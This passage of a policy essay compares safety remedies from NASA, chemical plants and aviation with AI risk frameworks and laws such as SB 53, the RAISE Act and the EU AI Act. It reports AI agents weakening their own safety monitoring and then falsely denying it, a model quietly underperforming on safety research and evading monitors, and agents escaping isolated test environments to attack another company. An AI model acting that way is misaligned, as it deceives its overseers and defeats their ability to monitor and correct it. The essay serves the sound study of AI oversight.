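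Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October were more troubling for its new safeguards because they were recent. ABC News reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Monitoring is a weak barrier if the monitored agents can change its settings, because an agent with that access can both cause harm and hide it.

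On 4 November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been underperforming on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, which the company linked to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. The system card had warned in September that the monitors might miss deliberate underperformance, but the evidence for this came from tests in which researchers had told Astra to underperform.

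OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Under the 2025 framework, most requirements depended on a model's level of dangerous capability, while the newer rules give more weight to how the model behaves.

### Which mechanisms the case shows

| Mechanism | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Shown | Monitoring did not cover all training and testing with tools |
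| Separate analysis of parts | Shown | Isolated environments shared a service that agents could take over |
| Estimates fitted to a wanted answer | Not shown | OpenAI chose the stricter rating for Astra |
| Schedule pressure | Unknown | Short intervals before restarts and release, but also long pauses |
| Shifting limits | Unknown | No published Critical standard to compare with OpenAI's conduct |
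| Lost findings | Shown | Staff saw warning signs in May and June that did not stop the tests |

OpenAI warns in its technical report that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Blocking direct internet access worked as intended in each environment, but agents could get around the block through the shared service. The agents also shared what they learned, so an assessment of one agent in one environment would have missed much of the danger.

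The lost findings are the best documented. People at OpenAI had noticed the messages between agents in May, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp why the messages mattered even after investigators discovered the takeover in early July. The on-call staff in June had an innocent-looking explanation, because hacking is expected in a hacking test. NASA's engineers had similarly accepted eroded seals because they could explain the erosion. The on-call staff's one decision is not enough to show that standards were drifting, but it let the test continue for another week.

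The case for releasing Astra relied on a favourable comparison while the institute's less favourable result was still under investigation, so a critic could reasonably call it a fitted estimate. However, OpenAI published that result and many others that weakened its case. Showing that the answer OpenAI wanted had shaped the estimate would require evidence that it chose or discounted tests because of what they implied for the release, as NASA did when it replaced the boosters' failure record with an assumption.

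The role of schedule pressure is harder to judge. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests two days after it discovered the takeover, and it released Astra before the institute had finished. It may have been rushing for commercial reasons, or it may have sincerely believed that the faults were fixed and the remaining tests would change little. Internal messages could settle this, particularly if they show whether anyone asked for more time and what answer they got. But OpenAI also held back its largest training run and shelved GPT-6.1, which suggests that it did not always put the schedule first.

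Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether it already had a Critical standard in August. If it was still developing one while work on Astra continued, it turned a duty to halt into a duty to slow down. A similar problem may arise with monitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond "a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it gives no figure. If it chooses the figure after measuring the next model, the limit will not restrain it much.

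Astra took no part in the attack, so the framework's definition of Critical ability gave OpenAI more reason than the attack alone to tighten security around that model in particular and to tell the public about it within a day. But the two-week pause in training began before the statement of 7 August, and OpenAI attributes it to the attack as well as to early signs of what Astra could do. The framework's thresholds had also been in force throughout May and June, while agents were already getting onto the internet, but they did not lead anyone to stop the tests.

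## Which remedies have worked in other industries and which could work in AI companies

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing with tools only after its agents had broken into another company. NASA and the chemical industry also adopted many of their remedies for bad risk assessments after a disaster. They have since had decades to find out how well these work. Each remedy addresses a particular failure:

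| Failure | Remedy | Example from an older industry | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company leaves a hazard out | An outside body checks or sets the scope | British safety reports | The EU code's list of risks |
| Every part passes but the whole is too dangerous | A limit on total risk, with a margin for unknown risks | NASA's limit for crewed capsules, without the margin | None |
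| Analysts fit the estimate to the answer | Written assumptions that others can check | NASA's 2004 rule on PRA | System cards and Risk Reports, mostly in words |
| A deadline cuts testing short | A minimum testing period | Flight hours for new aircraft | 20 working days in the EU code |
| The limit moves when a product gets close to it | Limits that someone else sets in advance | British limits on the risk to workers and neighbours | None in force |
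| Objections don't reach the decision | A safety authority with its own budget | NASA's technical authority | Evaluators inside companies, without a veto |
| Recommendations stay open | A duty to settle each one | The US process safety rule | No general duty |

### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

NASA was slow to return to calculating risk after Challenger. In July 2004, it issued a rule that requires a full-scope probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for crewed flights, nuclear payloads and launch vehicles (NASA, 2004). The rule also covers missions with a narrow launch window, which are especially exposed to schedule pressure. Analysts must cover every kind of failure, from the death of the crew to a mission that ends early, and state how uncertain their results are.

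Smaller NASA projects, such as Earth-observing satellites, may do a limited analysis or none, but the manager has to record and justify that decision and brief an oversight committee. Under a similar rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to argue, before the release of GPT-4.1, that it didn't need a system card. NASA's managers must also tell everyone involved what the analysts assumed and which risks dominate. This makes it harder to hide a weak assumption from the engineers, though managers don't have to tell the public.

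The rule leaves the acceptable level of risk for others in the agency to define. For the capsules that carry crews to the space station, NASA set a limit of 1 in 270 for the chance of losing the crew on a mission. Before Starliner's crewed flight it calculated a risk of about 1 in 295, so the capsule passed, and then five thrusters failed on the approach. One flight can't prove the estimate wrong. But Benjamin and colleagues found that in new and complex systems the total risk is typically about five times the calculated one, which would have put Starliner at 1 in 59. To stay within the limit with that margin, its calculated risk would have had to be below 1 in 1,350:

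270 × 5 = 1,350

A new spacecraft would struggle to meet that figure. An agency that included the margin would probably have to accept a higher limit for early flights and tell the crew about it.

To deal with objections that managers ignore, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended in 2003 that NASA create an independent technical authority to control the engineering requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint on launching with damaged booster seals. NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer, but in 2006 it moved much of it into the engineering departments of its centres.

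The new arrangement faced a serious test that summer, before a launch of the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, who had signed the 2004 rule, recommended waiting until engineers had redesigned more of the foam on the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their dissent on record but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged the orbiter. Discovery came home safely. Unlike the Thiokol engineers' warning in 1986, the two officials' objection reached the person who made the decision, and he had to answer it in public. But despite their strong formal standing, they could only advise him.

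NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. Up to then it had lost two crews in 113 flights. If the reforms had changed nothing, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been:

(1 − 2/113)^22 = 0.68

The clean record is therefore weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA also changed the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so even a much longer record would not show how much the technical authority contributed.

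### Chemical plants and their regulators

In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a process safety rule for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Employers must analyse the hazards of each process and update the analysis at least every five years. They must promptly resolve the analysis team's recommendations, write a schedule for the work and document what they did. They must also assess most equipment changes before making them, a requirement that would have obliged somebody to check the bypass pipe at Flixborough.

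The Texas City refinery kept to the five-year cycle, and its review teams still missed the danger of an overfilled tower. OSHA had found part of the problem in 1992, when it cited Amoco over a similar drum and stack at the refinery, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement. A duty to close recommendations also does little without follow-up inspections. After the explosion, OSHA fined BP $21 million and BP agreed to correct the hazards. Four years later OSHA proposed another $87 million in fines, partly because it had found that BP had not made many of the corrections, and BP agreed in 2010 to pay $50.6 million for those failures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA had carried out few of the thorough planned inspections that might have exposed such problems earlier.

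Britain puts the burden of proving safety on the operators of its most hazardous sites. Since the 1980s, they have had to submit a safety report, which must now demonstrate that they have taken all the measures necessary to prevent a major accident. The Health and Safety Executive and an environmental regulator assess the report and must prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient. Operators review the report at least every five years and pay for the regulators' time. The Health and Safety Executive has also published risk limits in advance, treating a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as generally intolerable.

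The Buncefield depot was one of these sites. Before a petrol tank there overflowed in December 2005, nobody who assessed the site's hazards had anticipated an explosion as severe as the one that followed, because the industry expected spilled petrol to burn in a pool. A regulator can't correct the scope of an assessment if it shares the industry's assumptions about what can happen. Setting a limit in advance also doesn't prevent analysts from misapplying it. In the fuel-tank studies that followed the explosion, analysts compared the risk from a single scenario with a limit meant for all scenarios combined.

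It is difficult to measure how much either system has reduced major accidents. Suppose that 1,000 plants have one major accident a year between them and a new rule halves the rate. Over ten years, they would have about five accidents instead of ten. Even if the rule did nothing, there would be a 7% chance of five or fewer. The plants would also have changed in many other ways in that time.

There is better evidence that inspection reduces frequent harms such as everyday injuries. In a 2012 study, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state's regulator had inspected at random with similar workplaces it had not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others, with no detectable loss of jobs. The study doesn't establish that inspection also reduces rare disasters, since the Texas City refinery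 reported low rates of ordinary injury before the explosion.

### Fixed rules and calculated risks

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine calculated probabilities with deterministic requirements, which are fixed rules that a system must satisfy however unlikely the event. In aviation, for example, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, conventionally less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

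Flight tests alone could never establish the probability. US rules require at least 300 hours of reliability flying for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine. Under the 3/n rule, 300 hours without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100 per hour, so regulators also require analysis of the design. The ban on single faults that could cause a catastrophe helps because engineers can check it without knowing the exact probability, but it depends on someone classifying the fault's severity correctly. Boeing had rated a malfunction of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so the ban did not stop the company from making the system rely on one sensor.

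Touzet and colleagues propose that AI developers build scenarios from the first hazard to the final harm and estimate the likelihood of each step, allowing for dependencies between steps. Independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance. The proposal combines several of the remedies in the table. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, which scored the companies' frameworks, so they have a stake in this approach. They credit risk management with dramatic gains in safety in the older industries, but better engineering and lessons from accidents also contributed, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

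### Four reasons AI is harder

AI companies have little failure data. NASA's rule describes PRA as a method for rare and severe events with "limited statistical data", so a lack of past catastrophes doesn't rule it out. But NASA can collect data on parts such as valves and pumps. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers have no comparable blueprint of a neural network, because training produces its internal structure. They suggest using expert judgement carefully and updating estimates after every incident and test. They also argue that companies should treat a capability score as an input to a risk estimate, not as the estimate itself. By late 2026, analysts had more incidents to update from. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments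 and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Such incidents can't reveal the rate of catastrophes, but they can help analysts estimate how likely the early steps of a scenario are.

The same opacity makes fixed guarantees difficult. Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe AI, which could take years. In the meantime, a company can impose fixed rules on a model's surroundings, such as forbidding any agent to hold a credential that lets it change its own monitoring. Engineers could check compliance without understanding the neural network, and this rule addresses the weakness behind the two cases OpenAI described in October.

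AI systems also change monthly, so a review every five years would come several generations too late. The review before each change is the part of the US process safety rule that transfers best. A company would still have to decide which changes matter, because fully assessing every checkpoint would take time that testers need for the most dangerous ones. Touzet and colleagues recommend that analysts continually update their modelling, which works only if the company keeps the earlier scenarios and revises them instead of starting again.

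Unlike a chemical plant, an AI model may behave better because it is being inspected. The closest industrial parallel is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to examine real use, as OpenAI did when it replayed its own staff's coding tasks. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception themselves and investigators could find it in the code. A model might also recognise a replay. Still, the case suggests that regulators should not rely only on tests the product can recognise.

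The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI company's rivals may not wait while it takes precautions. OSHA's rule applied to every American plant with enough of the listed chemicals, so a careful company did not have to bear the cost alone. A law can do the same for AI companies within one country or market, but it can't bind a developer abroad that sells nothing there. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, but that democratic governments can slow it and negotiate with China while keeping export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If the lead is smaller than that, a long delay is much riskier than a short one. But a company needs little time to publish its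 assumptions or resolve the recommendations in its risk assessments, so competition is a poor argument against a rule requiring either.

### What the law requires in America

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then holds the developer to it. The state's attorney general enforces the law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so officials have to rely on whistleblowers, press reports and their own suspicions. OSHA's rule had much the same weakness in practice, although OSHA had the power to inspect.

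The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes harm such as death or injury. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws instead. A reporting rule that excludes near misses leaves out the most useful evidence about rare disasters, as the shuttle's eroded seals showed.

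Defenders of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, see it as a way to gather evidence. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes it as a blueprint for transparency measures that produce such evidence. Carnegie's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), develops the argument. It warns that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and it enables officials to verify what the companies say.

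According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Ziosi and her co-authors think the state must also increase its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The "trust" half of the policy is currently much more developed than the "verify" half.

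California has begun to fill that gap. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. On 18 November his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. These measures would address the choice of scope, and possibly the shifting of limits, but they are not yet law.

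New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and publish yearly reports. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against prescribing particular tests but a weaker one against setting a limit on risk, because the limit doesn't need to change with each model.

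### The European code and its enforcement

The EU has gone further in deciding which hazards companies must address. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights. This has already had some effect, since OpenAI's document for legal requirements covers manipulation even though its Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. But the missing ratings that Forlini reported suggest that companies given a longer list of hazards won't necessarily assess each one.

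The EU's code of practice also describes a testing period of "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before its release on 7 August. That was apparently the longest documented access to a recent model when miclchen wrote the post. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A minimum period would protect evaluators from the shortest deadlines, but it doesn't specify what they must do with the time, and a company could meet it by giving them 20 days of slow access to an early version.

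Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures, restrict access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

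The Commission's AI Office has few staff for a body with this much power. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also has channels for public complaints and whistleblowers. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Commission can now obtain evidence that a company would prefer to keep, on a scale that no American state can yet match, but it is too early to tell whether it will do so before an accident.

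### A waiting period before internal use

These rules give outsiders little control over the days just after training, when a company may put its strongest model to work before anyone has tested it properly. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use can itself pose unacceptable risks, and so can merely storing a powerful model that someone might steal. In November 2026, annawang proposed the fixed delay that begins when a developer files a model's hash with an auditor. Amodei suggested a narrower delay, for AI research only. Brinton proposed an alternative in *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026): companies should use only publicly released models for their research. The versions differ a good deal:

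| Version | What has to wait | How long |
|---|---|---|
| annawang's proposal | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days at first, perhaps 90 later |
| Anthropic's current practice | Research aimed at improving future models | 14 days after training |
| Amodei's proposal for the industry | AI research inside companies | 60 to 90 days after training |
| An AI Futures Project idea that annawang cites | AI research | 9 months after training |
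| Brinton's proposal | AI research | Until public release |

In annawang's version, the rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. The wait would lengthen over time because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents or long tasks, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for one purpose, such as stopping a model that was already causing damage.

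The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking this too, but thought developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. Pausing training would also let improvements in method accumulate, which could cause a sudden jump when training resumed.

The obvious drawback of a waiting period is slower research. Gould and Bostock (2026) tried to estimate the delay in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock consider such a short delay a failure, since Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year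 or two. Their figures depend on a forecast of something that has never happened, so they are more useful for comparing waiting periods than for predicting dates.

If the rule is mainly meant to let people test a model before it starts work on its successors, a small effect on the pace of research also favours the rule, because companies can do that testing without much delay. Anthropic's 14 days contain ten working days, half the period in the EU code. That would be enough for Apollo's thousands of automated runs, but perhaps not for the sort of investigation that Apollo declined to rush for Opus 4.6.

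A more serious weakness of the waiting period is that it permits safety testing, and the July attack happened during a test. A company could comply with the waiting period even if its model attacked other companies in the first week of evaluation, so the rule needs strict conditions for testing. A long wait also prevents staff from using a better-behaved model, unless the auditor agrees that there is an emergency.

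Delaying only the public release could make matters worse, because a company's private models can move further ahead while outsiders study an old one. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against it unless the company also delays development and internal use. Brinton's rule would prevent that gap, but it would give a company a strong reason to release a dangerous model so that its own researchers could use it.

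### What Anthropic has offered

Anthropic has gone beyond the 14-day wait. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the weights. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and moved more than 100 people to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if progress was too slow.

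The delay is a real concession in a competitive market, and the law did not require it, but Anthropic could easily reverse it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut, so its managers will now have to justify such delays to shareholders as well.

Amodei has therefore asked Congress to pass a law that binds all frontier AI companies. Under his proposal, they would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, which would correct the narrow scope of testing tied to release. The law would also require audits, give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and limit how fast AI can improve AI. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused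 by its negligence. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on state rules and liability, but thinks that even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread is "woefully inadequate". The five headings of Amodei's outline set no numerical limit on risk, so a law based on it could still leave open how much risk is acceptable, a question the companies' frameworks avoid.

### When procedure becomes paperwork

Any of these remedies can produce documents without making anything safer. The Nimrod's safety case was itself a remedy, which the Ministry of Defence had required so that somebody would look for dangers like the one that destroyed the aircraft. Critics of regulation can fairly point out that engineers who fill in more forms have less time to inspect equipment, and that managers who see a thick report may assume someone else has done the thinking.

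Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the accident, wanted the armed forces to keep using safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted the people who operated the aircraft to write them, with less reliance on outside contractors. An AI company's safety case might then be a few pages listing the main ways a model could cause a disaster, the evidence that it won't, and the name of the person who must stop work if that evidence no longer holds.

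The NASA software testers whom Feynman admired also followed a procedure, but their procedure was to look for faults in the program. So far, American states have mostly required AI companies to write and file reports. The European Commission can examine the models themselves, but its 36 evaluators will have little time to do so if they spend most of it reading what companies send them.
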